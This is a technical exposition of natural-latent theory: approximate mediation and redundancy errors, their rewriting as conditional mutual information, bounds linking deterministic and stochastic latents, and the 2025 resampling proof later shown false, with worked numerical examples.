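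Alice can use a copy of X1 as her latent. It is an exact mediator, and X1 determines it. X2 also determines it unless the channel is broken, in which case a million bits are missing, so the redundancy error is about 2^−50 × 1,000,000, or a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant, which is an exact redund. Its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit, because he thinks the observables are almost certainly independent. Both agents therefore have a nearly perfect natural latent, even though Alice's contains a million bits more than Bob's.

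The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Alice expects the output to match the input, and Bob gives any particular matching pair about 2^50 times less probability than she does, so the log-ratio is about 50 bits. The same reasoning applies in the other direction to the mismatched pairs that Bob expects.

This example rules out any bound proportional to the divergence. With N bits and a probability of 2^−k for the other hypothesis, the divergence is about k bits, the errors are about N / 2^k, and the latents differ by N bits. If N = 2^(k/2), the errors shrink towards zero as k grows, while the difference between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence.

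However, a divergence of 50 bits is small only compared with a million. Alice and Bob disagree about almost everything the channel will do, and one transmission would settle the disagreement, because Alice would know the channel is broken if the output differed from the input, and Bob would have overwhelming evidence that it works if they matched. The example therefore refutes a proportional bound, but it does not show that agents with nearly identical expectations would have different latents.

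Some readers of the post doubted that the behaviour was a defect. One compared it to a paper reporting a decisive experiment, which can rightly lead researchers to replace most of their concepts even if it is short. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis, instead of deriving one latent from the mixture.

The second suggestion is close to a latent that Alice and Bob could share. This latent, Λ, is the message if the output matches the input, and blank otherwise. The observables are almost exactly independent given Λ. Given either observable alone, the only uncertainty about Λ is whether the message got through. That uncertainty is at most 1 bit for any probability that the channel works, and less than a trillionth of a bit for Alice and Bob. They can therefore use the same natural latent, although Alice expects it to contain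 a million bits and Bob expects it to be blank.

A follow-up post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, gives a general theorem of this kind. If a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of distributions and remains so when the mixture's weights change, it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. The shared latent meets this condition, but a copy of X1 and a constant do not, because at equal weights each has an error of about half a million bits.

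Wentworth considered other solutions in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. One was to replace KL divergence with a stricter measure of closeness, but he wanted to keep KL divergence because of its connections with information theory and thermodynamics. Another was to assume one true distribution and ask both agents to find latents that are natural over it. An addendum from July 2024 proves that latents built by resampling have a bound when the distributions differ. But the bound includes a factor of n, the number of observables, and the post calls it mediocre.

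### Neural networks with nearly identical predictions

A divergence of fifty bits is too large to show whether a small one would be safe. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (NeurIPS 2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues studied a related question about neural networks and proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them and still represent their inputs very differently.

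Their result covers models that assign a vector f(x) to each input x and a vector g(y) to each label y. The probability of label y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's input vectors into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues asked whether anything similar holds when the probabilities are only close.

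Their counterexample starts with a model whose inputs form clusters, one for each label. A second model arranges the same clusters differently, so that different labels are neighbours. Both models give each input the same most likely label. The researchers then lengthen all the label vectors and leave the input vectors where they were. Each model puts more and more of its probability on the top label, so the two models' predictions converge.

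| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The canonical correlation would be 1 if a linear map related the two sets of input vectors. It stays near zero while the divergence falls almost ten-thousandfold.

KL divergence weights each label by its probability. If two models are both nearly certain that a picture shows a truck, the divergence barely changes with whether the small remaining probability goes to ships or to horses. But where that probability goes determines which clusters lie next to the trucks.

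Nielsen and colleagues saw such rearrangements in image classifiers they trained with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and a canonical correlation of 0.55. But the divergence between them was about 1.1, so this case is much weaker evidence about near-identical predictions than the theorem is.

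They also found a measure of distance between models that does limit how much the models' representations can differ. It compares log-probabilities across inputs and labels without giving less weight to unlikely labels. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. For the CIFAR-10 models, the distance was too large for the bound to be informative. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations.

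This theorem strengthens the case against relying on KL divergence alone, because the divergence in it is small by any standard. It doesn't directly refute a claim about natural latents, because its representations need not be mediators or redunds, and it compares them using only linear maps, while the natural-latent theorems allow any function.

Readers of *Natural Latents* raised the problem of approximate agreement in 2025 and were told that a version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction avoids it. A Solomonoff inductor considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. This version measures information by the lengths of programs that reproduce particular data, so the agents don't need a common probability distribution. One reader objected that both agents must then have observed exactly the same data. If so, the Solomonoff version would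 cover two scientists who interpret one dataset differently, but would need further work to cover two who have collected slightly different datasets.

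## The same errors as conditional mutual information, 2025

A graph error is awkward to calculate with because it compares two whole joint distributions. In May 2025, in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize for a theorem about redunds. A reader considering the problem noticed that the error of a redundancy graph is a conditional mutual information, and a reply extended this to every graph in the post. In late October, Aram Ebtekar used the same translation in *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* to prove the main theorems about natural latents in a few lines each.

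### From graph error to mutual information

The graph for redundancy from X2 alone is X1 → X2 → Λ. Write E[...] for the average under the true distribution P. The reader's derivation then has five steps:

1. Write out the definition of the graph error: E[ log2 ( P[X1, X2, Λ] / (P[X1] · P[X2 | X1] · P[Λ | X2]) ) ].
2. Expand the numerator with the chain rule of probability: P[X1, X2, Λ] = P[X1] · P[X2 | X1] · P[Λ | X1, X2].
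3. Cancel P[X1] and P[X2 | X1], which appear above and below. This leaves E[ log2 ( P[Λ | X1, X2] / P[Λ | X2] ) ].
4. Split the logarithm into two averages: H(Λ | X2) − H(Λ | X1, X2).
5. This difference is the definition of I(Λ; X1 | X2).

Swapping X1 and X2 gives I(Λ; X2 | X1) for the other redundancy graph.

The mediation graph X1 ← Λ → X2 works the same way. The numerator expands to P[Λ] · P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | X1, Λ] and the denominator is P[Λ] · P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ], so only the last factors survive:

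E[ log2 ( P[X2 | X1, Λ] / P[X2 | Λ] ) ] = H(X2 | Λ) − H(X2 | X1, Λ) = I(X1; X2 | Λ)

Neither derivation assumes that the errors are small. For two observables and a latent, a bound stated in one notation therefore also holds in the other, with the same constants.

The reply in the bounty discussion gave the general rule that, for any three variables, the graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all have the error I(X; Z | Y), because they represent the same factorisation. (The remaining arrangement with Y in the middle, X → Y ← Z, has the error I(X; Z) instead.) Setting Z equal to X gives the deterministic case, since I(X; X | Y) = H(X | Y).

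Another reader asked how to choose among three equivalent graphs. The reply was that the choice depends on which conditional distribution one has in mind. Someone who thinks of a coin's bias as an estimate made from the flips is working with P[Λ | X1, X2], and will find it easier to put Λ at the end, as in X1 → X2 → Λ. The graph Λ → X1 → X2 is better suited to someone who thinks of the bias as generating the flips, and so is working with P[X1, X2 | Λ].

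### Private noise

Steps 4 and 5 also give the exact relationship between stochastic and deterministic redundancy. Moving one term to the other side gives

H(Λ | X2) = I(Λ; X1 | X2) + H(Λ | X1, X2)

The left side is the deterministic redundancy error, and the first term on the right is the stochastic redundancy error. The last term, H(Λ | X1, X2), is the randomness that remains in the latent when both observables are known.

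Here are the three quantities for some latents of the noisy-copy pair, in bits, when only X2 is available.

| Latent | Stochastic error | Private noise | Deterministic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of X1 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| An independent fair coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wyner's mediator W | 0.171 | 0.127 | 0.298 |

Neither term on the right can be negative, so a latent that satisfies the deterministic conditions to within ε also satisfies the stochastic ones to within ε. The reverse holds only if the private noise is small. The noise is the same whichever observable is missing, so it adds equally to both redundancy errors. If Λ is a function of X1 and X2 together, there is no private noise, and the deterministic and stochastic errors are equal.

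Only some private noise can be removed without loss. Dropping the independent coin loses nothing, because it has no connection with the observables. Most of the noise in W comes from the fair coin flip that sets its value when X1 and X2 disagree, and this flip makes W depend equally on the two observables. If W always took the value of X1 instead, it would have no noise and would still be an exact mediator, but its stochastic error given X2 would rise from 0.171 to 0.469 bits.

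### A mediator determines a redund

The central theorem of the September 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell is the deterministic result from 2024. If I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε_med, and H(Λ′ | X1) and H(Λ′ | X2) are both at most ε_red, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with graphs, while Ebtekar's proof uses only the definition of conditional mutual information and some standard inequalities. The two approaches are closely related and can be written in matching steps.

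1. **Start with mediation.** In graph form, X1 ← Λ → X2 has an error of at most ε_med. In information form, I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε_med.
2. **Attach a copy of Λ′ to X2.** By the dangly-bit lemma, the graph X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′ has an error of at most ε_med + ε_red. In information form, the chain rule gives I(X1; X2, Λ′ | Λ) = I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(X1; Λ′ | X2, Λ). The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X2), so the total is again at most ε_med + ε_red.
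3. **Attach another copy of Λ′ to X1.** The graph Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′ has an error of at most ε_med + 2ε_red. In information form, putting Λ′ next to X1 as well adds H(Λ′ | X1, Λ), which is at most H(Λ′ | X1). So I(X1, Λ′; X2, Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.
4. **Drop the observables.** The graph Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′ remains. Deleting variables never increases a KL divergence, and the error of this graph is H(Λ′ | Λ). In information form, deleting variables never increases a mutual information, and I(Λ′; Λ′ | Λ) is H(Λ′ | Λ).

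The information proof gives something slightly stronger on the way, because it never has to drop Λ from the conditions:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1, Λ) + H(Λ′ | X2, Λ)

No smaller constants would work in the theorem. Let a, b and c be independent fair bits, with X1 = (a, b), X2 = (b, c) and Λ′ = (a, b, c). Each observable is missing one bit of Λ′, so ε_red = 1. If Λ is a constant, ε_med is the one bit that the observables share. A constant gives no information about Λ′, so all 3 bits of Λ′ remain uncertain, which equals the bound of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Replacing the fair bits with heavily biased ones makes every error arbitrarily small, and the bound still holds with equality.

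The two latents can belong to different models, and only one of them has to be a mediator. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post described a possible use, in which a person and an AI agree in their predictions about some future observations. The AI has a latent that mediates between those observations, and the person cares about a redund. Once the AI has made the observations, the person can in principle work out the redund from the AI's latent without seeing the data. The reader cautioned that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. A reply added that this kind of updating could run into the problem of approximate agreement.

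### Carol's coin

The paper's numerical example uses two batches of 1000 coin flips, with a uniform prior over the coin's bias. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the majority outcome of the first batch, which a person called Carol records as the median of the flips. Only the error H(Λ′ | X2) needs calculation.

Only the number of heads matters in each batch. Call the numbers N1 and N2, and let n = 1000. Before any flips, N2 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1000. The probability of N1 given N2 is a ratio of binomial coefficients, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m:

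P[N1 | N2] = C(N1 + N2, N1) · C(2n − N1 − N2, n − N1) / C(2n + 1, n)

As a check, when n = 1 the second flip matches the first with probability 2/3, which is Laplace's answer for a coin of unknown bias.

Wentworth and Lorell evaluate this in a short Python script, which needs only 1001² combinations of N1 and N2. For each N2, the script computes the probabilities of a heads majority and a tails majority and the entropy of that distribution, then averages the entropy over N2. This gives the 0.058 bits quoted earlier.

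They also give a rough argument for this size. The median is uncertain only if the bias is near one half, and 1000 flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Biases from 0.47 to 0.53 make up 6% of the possible range. The median has up to 1 bit of uncertainty in that interval and almost none elsewhere, so the average should be roughly 0.06 bits.

As before, the theorem's bound is about 0.12 bits, or 0.058 if one tracks the two redundancy errors separately, which the paper leaves as an exercise. The remaining gap between 0.058 and the true value of 0.041 arises because predicting the first batch's majority from the second batch involves sampling noise from both batches, while predicting it from the bias involves noise from only the first. This makes the range of doubtful cases √2 times wider, and 0.041 × √2 is 0.058.

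### The stochastic version

An earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, from March 2025, relies on essentially the same theorem as the December 2023 one, which allows private noise. Stated in terms of conditional mutual information, that theorem bounds I(Λ′; X1, X2 | Λ) instead of H(Λ′ | Λ).

The March paper explains why this version has to assume that the two latents are independent given the observables. Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of the observables, and each has a rule for drawing a latent from them. This doesn't determine the joint distribution of the two latents, because the noise in Alice's rule could depend on the noise in Bob's in many ways. The error in the independence assumption is ε_ind = I(Λ; Λ′ | X1, X2), which is zero if Alice resamples her latent.

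A short proof starts from the information that X1 and Λ together give about Λ′ once X2 is known. The chain rule allows two ways of splitting it:

I(Λ′; X1 | X2) + I(Λ′; Λ | X1, X2) = I(Λ′; Λ | X2) + I(Λ′; X1 | X2, Λ)

The terms on the left are at most ε_red and ε_ind. Nothing on the right is negative, so I(Λ′; X1 | X2, Λ) ≤ ε_red + ε_ind, and by symmetry the same holds with X1 and X2 swapped. It remains to bring in the mediator:

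I(Λ′; X2 | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X1; X2 | Λ) = I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X2 | X1, Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε_red + ε_ind

Adding I(Λ′; X1 | X2, Λ) to I(Λ′; X2 | Λ) gives everything that Λ′ conveys about the observables beyond Λ:

I(Λ′; X1, X2 | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red + 2ε_ind

The graphical proofs give a bound of 2(ε_med + ε_red + ε_ind), which is larger than the chain-rule bound by one ε_med. If Alice resamples her latent, the chain-rule bound is ε_med + 2ε_red, the same as in the deterministic theorem. Ebtekar's proof of the stochastic version uses the symmetry of co-information, a three-way information measure. It handles one observable at a time and sums the results.

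Deterministic redundancy makes the extra assumption unnecessary because it already limits the information the latents share given X1 and X2. That information, I(Λ; Λ′ | X1, X2), is at most H(Λ′ | X1, X2), the noise private to Λ′. This noise is in turn at most H(Λ′ | X1), which is at most ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell later called the March paper "mediocre" and blamed the stochastic definition, which put a confusing caveat on every result. They had known about the cleaner deterministic alternative when they wrote the paper. In the discussion of the *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, the reason given for keeping noisy latents was that they are much more relevant to the models Bayesian agents actually have. Restricting the theory to functions would probably mean "assuming our way out of reality" unless someone could prove that a deterministic latent exists whenever a stochastic one does.

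### The same theorem for individual strings

The argument doesn't really depend on having a probability distribution, which entropy requires. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, from July 2024, replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. The post proves its result with an analogue of Bayes nets for program lengths.

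In this setting X1, X2, Λ and Λ′ become four particular strings, x1, x2, λ and λ′. The conditions are

- Mediation: K(x1 | λ) + K(x2 | λ) − K(x1, x2 | λ) ≤ ε_med
- Redundancy: K(λ′ | x1) ≤ ε_red and K(λ′ | x2) ≤ ε_red

A short program then turns λ into λ′. Ebtekar notes that the information-theoretic proofs carry over almost unchanged. The chain rule for program lengths is slightly inexact, so K(λ′ | λ) is at most ε_med + 2ε_red plus terms logarithmic in the strings' lengths.

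For example, let x1 and x2 be files containing two photographs of the same printed page, and let λ′ be the text on the page. A short program can read the text from either photograph. If a third file λ accounts for everything the photographs have in common, a short program can also extract the text from λ. This version doesn't require a probability distribution over photographs, but no algorithm computes K in general, so it is better suited to proofs than to measurement.

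### The converse

Wentworth and Lorell's argument that only a natural latent gives Alice her guarantee also works with errors. Suppose her latent Λ_A is a mediator and H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε for every exact mediator Λ_B that Bob might use. Setting Λ_B to X1 and then to X2 gives H(Λ_A | X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ_A | X2) ≤ ε, which are the two redundancy conditions with the same error ε.

Together, the two directions nearly determine how strong a guarantee naturality gives. If Bob's latent is an exact mediator, the largest uncertainty it could leave about Alice's latent is between ε_red and 2ε_red, where ε_red is the larger of her two redundancy errors. Both ends of the range are possible. For the noisy-copy pair, if Alice's latent is a copy of X1, no exact mediator can leave more than 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it, which is her redundancy error given X2. For the upper end, let X1 and X2 be independent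 fair bits and let Alice's latent record both, so that each of her redundancy errors is 1 bit. A constant is then an exact mediator, and if Bob uses one, it leaves all 2 bits of Alice's latent uncertain.

Readers of Wentworth and Lorell's post found the theorem's diagram easy to misread on two points that the text makes clear. First, the guarantee must hold for every mediator Bob could have, not only his actual one. Otherwise, one could not substitute X1 and X2 for Bob's latent. Second, Alice's latent must be a mediator by assumption. A constant also has the guarantee, because any latent of Bob's determines it, but it is useless as an explanation.

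In the stochastic version with n observables, Wentworth and Lorell use the same trick, letting Bob's latent be all the observables except one, a set that is always a mediator. Alice's latent must then depend on the data in a way that survives the removal of any single observable, so the converse yields weak rather than strong redundancy.

### What each form is good for

For two observables, the choice between the forms is a matter of convenience. The reader who first made the translation in the *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* discussion found mutual information "much nicer to work with", if only for its notation, and the proofs above support that view. The chain rule splits a quantity into exact pieces, which makes it easy to see which pieces a proof drops. An unnecessary ε_med was removed from the stochastic bound in this way.

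Graphs are better when there are many variables or when the structure among them matters. Ebtekar, whose proofs are the shorter ones, credits the graphical approach with building machinery that works directly with causal structures. Take four variables in a chain, Y1 → Y2 → Y3 → Y4. The error of this graph is

I(Y3; Y1 | Y2) + I(Y4; Y1, Y2 | Y3)

Reversing all the arrows gives a graph whose error, written the same way, is

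I(Y2; Y4 | Y3) + I(Y1; Y3, Y4 | Y2)

The bookkeeping rule immediately shows that the two sums are equal, because a chain and its reversal allow exactly the same distributions. Checking this from the formulas alone would require expanding both. With ten variables, the graph still fits on one line, but the formulas become long enough that mistakes are easy to miss.

Every graph error splits into terms like these, so the information form can express anything the graphs can. It sometimes needs more than one term to do so, and in those cases the choice of form begins to affect the results.

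### More than two observables

With n observables, the mediation graph has an arrow from Λ to each of them. Its error is the conditional total correlation, which *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* uses as the mediation error:

TC(X | Λ) = H(X1 | Λ) + ... + H(Xn | Λ) − H(X1, ..., Xn | Λ)

For n = 2 this is I(X1; X2 | Λ). For larger n, several conditional mutual informations could take its place, and they can differ greatly.

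Variables can be dependent given Λ even when every pairwise error is zero. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, let X3 indicate whether they match, and let Λ be a constant. Any two of the X variables are independent, so all the pairwise errors are zero. But any two determine the third, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Another option, which Ebtekar's stochastic theorem uses, is to measure how much information each observable shares with all the others combined, given Λ. This detects the dependence among the matching coins, but its scale differs from that of total correlation. For 100 copies of one fair bit with a constant latent, each copy shares 1 bit with the other 99, while the total correlation is 100 − 1 = 99 bits. A 1-bit bound on the mediation error therefore means very different things in the two versions, and bounds from one can't be applied directly to the other.

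The same post rewrites the total correlation in a way that is useful for searching for latents:

TC(X | Λ) = TC(X) − [ I(X1; Λ) + ... + I(Xn; Λ) ] + I(X1, ..., Xn; Λ)

The first term doesn't depend on the latent. So among latents with the same total information about the data, the best mediator is the one with the most information about each observable, summed over the observables. For example, in the noisy-copy pair, a latent that copies X1 has a mediation error of 0.531 − (1 + 0.531) + 1 = 0.

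The proof of the main theorem needs redundancy over only two observables, provided Λ mediates between those two. This answers a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post, who asked whether redundancy had to hold over all n observables. Extra observables therefore don't have to weaken the theorem. If eight of a room's ten thermometers are unreliable, one can apply it to the two good ones. One observable is too few, because the proof attaches Λ′ in two places. With only X1, Λ′ could be a copy of X1 and Λ could be a constant.

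### Reference models that don't come from the data

The equality between the two forms also depends on the reference distribution. A graph error uses P's own conditional probabilities for the factors, and those are what cancelled in the derivation. People often have a model Q whose numbers come from somewhere else, such as a textbook or a different dataset. If Q factors along the graph, D_KL(P || Q) is the graph error plus the cost of Q's wrong numbers, as in the proof of factorisation transfer. Conditional mutual information measures only the first part. For example, let Λ be a copy of X1 in the noisy-copy pair, and let Q be a model with the right structure that assumes 1% noise instead of 10%. Λ is an exact mediator, so I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0. The KL divergence from P to Q is

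0.1 log2 (0.1 / 0.01) + 0.9 log2 (0.9 / 0.99) = 0.208 bits

The divergence comes entirely from the wrong noise rate, so a large divergence from a model may be unrelated to the independence condition.

For the same reason, mutual information can't express a disagreement between agents. Each error is a property of one distribution, but Alice's and Bob's predictions are two distributions. So rewriting the graph errors as mutual informations does not close the loophole that *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* leaves for agents whose predictions differ slightly.

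### Other divergences

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post who was considering replacing KL divergence asked which of its properties the proofs rely on. The answer was mainly additivity, meaning that the divergence of a product of independent parts is the sum of the parts' divergences and, more generally, that the error of a factorisation splits into one term per factor.

Total variation distance lacks this property. It is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, so it can't exceed 1. The example here is again the copy of X1 and the redundancy graph X1 → X2 → Λ, with several independent noisy-copy pairs, each with its own latent.

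| Number of pairs | KL divergence in bits | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.328 |
| 20 | 9.380 | 0.981 |

As the number of pairs increases, the KL divergence grows in proportion, while the total variation distance approaches its maximum and barely differs between 20 pairs and 200. With total variation, the factors P[X1] and P[X2 | X1] still cancel, so the distance for one pair is the average distance between P[Λ | X1, X2] and P[Λ | X2]. But the chain rule, which every proof in this section uses, no longer holds. Total variation does obey the triangle inequality, which could replace the chain rule in some arguments, but the bounds would have to be derived again. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit, so it can't be additive either.

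## From stochastic to deterministic latents: the 2025 proof and its failure

The theorems about deterministic latents are cleaner than those about stochastic ones, but fewer latents satisfy their conditions. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic latent approximately satisfies the mediation and redundancy conditions, some deterministic latent approximately satisfies its conditions too. They published a proof of their own in August, and in October Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that one of its steps was false.

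### The conjecture

Suppose a latent Λ satisfies the stochastic conditions to within ε:

I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε

The conjecture is that some latent Λ_D then satisfies the deterministic conditions to within a fixed multiple of ε:

I(X1; X2 | Λ_D) ≤ nε, H(Λ_D | X1) ≤ nε and H(Λ_D | X2) ≤ nε

The constant n must be the same for every distribution. Wentworth and Lorell hoped it would be 2 or 3. When ε is zero, the component label is a deterministic latent that satisfies the mediation and redundancy conditions.

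The conjecture doesn't require Λ_D to resemble Λ, but both latents would be approximately natural, so by the 2023 theorem they would carry nearly the same information about the observables. A constant could therefore serve as Λ_D only if Λ conveyed no more than a few multiples of ε about the observables.

A proof would let researchers look for stochastic natural latents and then apply the stronger theorems that hold for deterministic ones. Wentworth and Lorell note in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", that stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in a dataset. One searches for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any such triple would guarantee that a deterministic latent exists, with an error bound looser by a factor of n.

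### Dropping the low-order digits

An example with 32 coins shows why the conjecture is plausible. The coins have five-digit binary labels from 00000 to 11111, and their probability of heads rises with the label in equal steps from 0 to 1. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it in two batches of 200. The label is an exact mediator, and its stochastic redundancy error is about half a bit for each batch. But 200 flips can't reliably distinguish neighbouring coins, so about 1.7 bits of uncertainty about the label remain given one batch.

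Most of that uncertainty is in the last digits, and one can drop them. The approximate errors, in bits, are:

| Leading digits kept | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy error, each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.7 |

With three digits, every error is about as large as the full label's stochastic error, so n is close to 1 here. A general proof using this approach would have to show that a good cutoff always exists.

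Some latents, however, have no digits to drop. Wyner's mediator for the noisy-copy pair is a single noisy bit. The only way to coarsen it is to make it a constant, so removing its noise requires a different latent.

### Resampling

The August proof starts by resampling, which replaces a latent with a fresh draw that depends on only part of the data. Wentworth and Lorell had used a related construction in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which redraws each observable given all the others and uses the new values as the latent. With three batches of 500 die rolls, for example, the die's bias is estimated from two batches and used to simulate a new third, and this is repeated for each of the other batches. The simulated rolls keep the bias, which the batches share, and replace the rest with new noise.

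If any latent is natural to within some error, the resampled latent is natural to within a fixed multiple of that error, so large errors in the resampled latent rule out a good latent. In the test with 24 noisy measurements, the resampled latent had a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a strong redundancy error of 2.131 bits, almost the same errors as the true quantity θ. Given the theorem's constants, 9 and 7, this result excludes any latent whose errors are all below about 0.13 bits. But the proof needed at least three observables.

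Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, proposed a simpler version for two. Their new latent Λ′ is a draw from P[Λ | X2] that ignores X1:

P[X1, X2, Λ′] = P[X1, X2] · P[Λ | X2]

I(Λ′; X1 | X2) is exactly zero because Λ′ depends only on X2. They announced as a theorem that the other redundancy error, I(Λ′; X2 | X1), is at most 9ε.

Wyner's mediator, for example, starts with a redundancy error of 0.171 bits on each side. After resampling from X2, one error is zero and the other is 0.292 bits, well within the supposed limit of 1.54 bits.

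The same theorem was supposed to bound the mediation error, because the three conditions are symmetric, with each variable mediating between the other two. Redrawing Λ from X2 produces the same joint distribution as keeping Λ and redrawing X1 from X2. In the second case, X1 is treated as the latent, and the condition that Λ mediates becomes one of X1's redundancy conditions. The mediation error would then also be at most 9ε.

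### From a resampled latent to a deterministic one

The rest of the proof improves Λ′ until it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no error can be reduced without increasing another. The redundancy error that is already zero stays at zero, and the other two errors stay at or below 9ε.

Optimality then forces a surprising amount of structure. Let λ and λ′ be two values of the latent that are both possible for some value of X2. Setting the derivative of a weighted sum of the errors to zero gives, for some positive weights a and b,

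a log( P[X1 | λ] / P[X1 | λ′] ) = b log( P[X2 | λ] / P[X2 | λ′] )

The left side depends only on X1 and the right side only on X2, so both must be constant. P[X1 | λ] and P[X1 | λ′] each sum to 1, so the constant is zero. The two values of the latent therefore give the same distribution of X1.

Merging λ and λ′ doesn't change the mediation error, because X1 has the same distribution given either value, and it can't increase the redundancy errors. Once every such pair has been merged, each value of X2 is compatible with only one value of the latent, so X2 determines the latent. The latent's deterministic error given X1 therefore equals its stochastic error. The final errors would be 0, 9ε and 9ε, so n = 9.

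In one reader's example, the observables are whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples, and the latent is the temperature. Temperature accounts for the relation between the two observables, and either one gives most of the information about temperature that both give together, but neither reveals the exact temperature. Resampling draws a temperature given only the state of the mirror. Merging then probably leaves two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for temperatures at which it doesn't. Another reader observed that this works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures as fog.

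The proof showed that a suitable latent exists but gave no procedure for finding one. Gillen tried to skip the optimisation by transforming Λ′ directly, but none of his attempts worked. The reply was that resampling couldn't be skipped either, because Pareto-optimal latents are guaranteed to have the merging property only when one redundancy error is exactly zero. The argument therefore depended entirely on the resampling theorem.

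Wentworth and Lorell expected to abandon stochastic latents almost completely. They wrote their September 2025 paper in deterministic terms because of the proof, and later had to add a correction to the post that announced it. The theorems in the paper still hold, because each assumes the deterministic conditions outright. But without the proof, those conditions may be more restrictive than the stochastic ones.

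### The flaw

The resampling theorem had a short proof in three steps:

1. **Shrink the errors.** Replace Λ with a latent that equals Λ with probability p and is blank otherwise. Every redundancy error, before and after resampling, shrinks by the factor p. A bound on their ratio therefore holds for all errors if it holds for arbitrarily small ones.
2. **Approximate the divergence.** For two distributions P and Q that are close together, the KL divergence in natural units is about 2 Σ (√P − √Q)². This is twice the squared Hellinger distance, an ordinary Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
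3. **Add up distances.** The distances from P[Λ | X2] to P[Λ | X1, X2], from there to P[Λ | X1], and from there to P[Λ′ | X1] are each at most √(ε/2) on average. The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

Gillen at first called the shrinking step "magic" and was suspicious of how powerful it seemed. The difficulty is in combining it with the approximation, which requires Q/P to be close to 1 for every outcome that matters. But shrinking multiplies both probabilities by p, so their ratio doesn't change.

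For example, suppose an event has probability z under P and a millionth of that under Q, and a single alternative has the remaining probability under each. As z falls towards zero, the distributions become almost identical by any Euclidean measure, but the true divergence remains more than six times the approximation.

In the discussion of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth first suggested that the neglected terms might be harmless because they vanish as the probabilities shrink. But the terms that the approximation keeps vanish just as fast, so the relative error does not improve. Wentworth and Lorell accepted this after checking the code and the mathematics.

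Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, with a resampled error more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors. Both teams had seen such cases before but dismissed them because almost all the probability was on one outcome, which made rounding errors seem likely. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug before reconsidering. Arbitrary-precision software confirmed that the violation was real. Further work on the example, with some probabilities as small as 10^−91, showed that the ratio has no upper limit, so the theorem would fail with any larger constant too.

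Counting the mediation error as well did not easily solve the problem. In August, numerical searches had suggested that the resampled error is never much larger than the sum of all three original errors, but Gillen and Harwood found a case where it is 3.39 times the sum.

### How resampling can ruin a redund

A pair of smoke detectors shows the mechanism with less extreme numbers. Each detector has a one-in-a-million chance of sounding on a given day, and when one sounds, the other also sounds 99% of the time. The latent is a flag. When both detectors sound, it goes up with probability one in a thousand, and otherwise it never goes up.

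The flag is a good redund. Someone who hears both detectors gives the flag a probability of 0.001, and someone who hears only one gives it 0.00099. The log-ratio of these probabilities is 0.0145 bits, so each redundancy error is about 0.0145 bits per flag raised.

Now resample the flag from the second detector. It goes up with probability 0.00099 whenever that detector sounds, even if the first is silent, so 1% of flags now go up while the first detector is silent. Someone who knows only about that silence gives the second detector a chance of about one in 10^8 of sounding. For these flags the log-ratio is 26.6 bits, and the new error per flag is

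0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 26.6 = 0.28 bits

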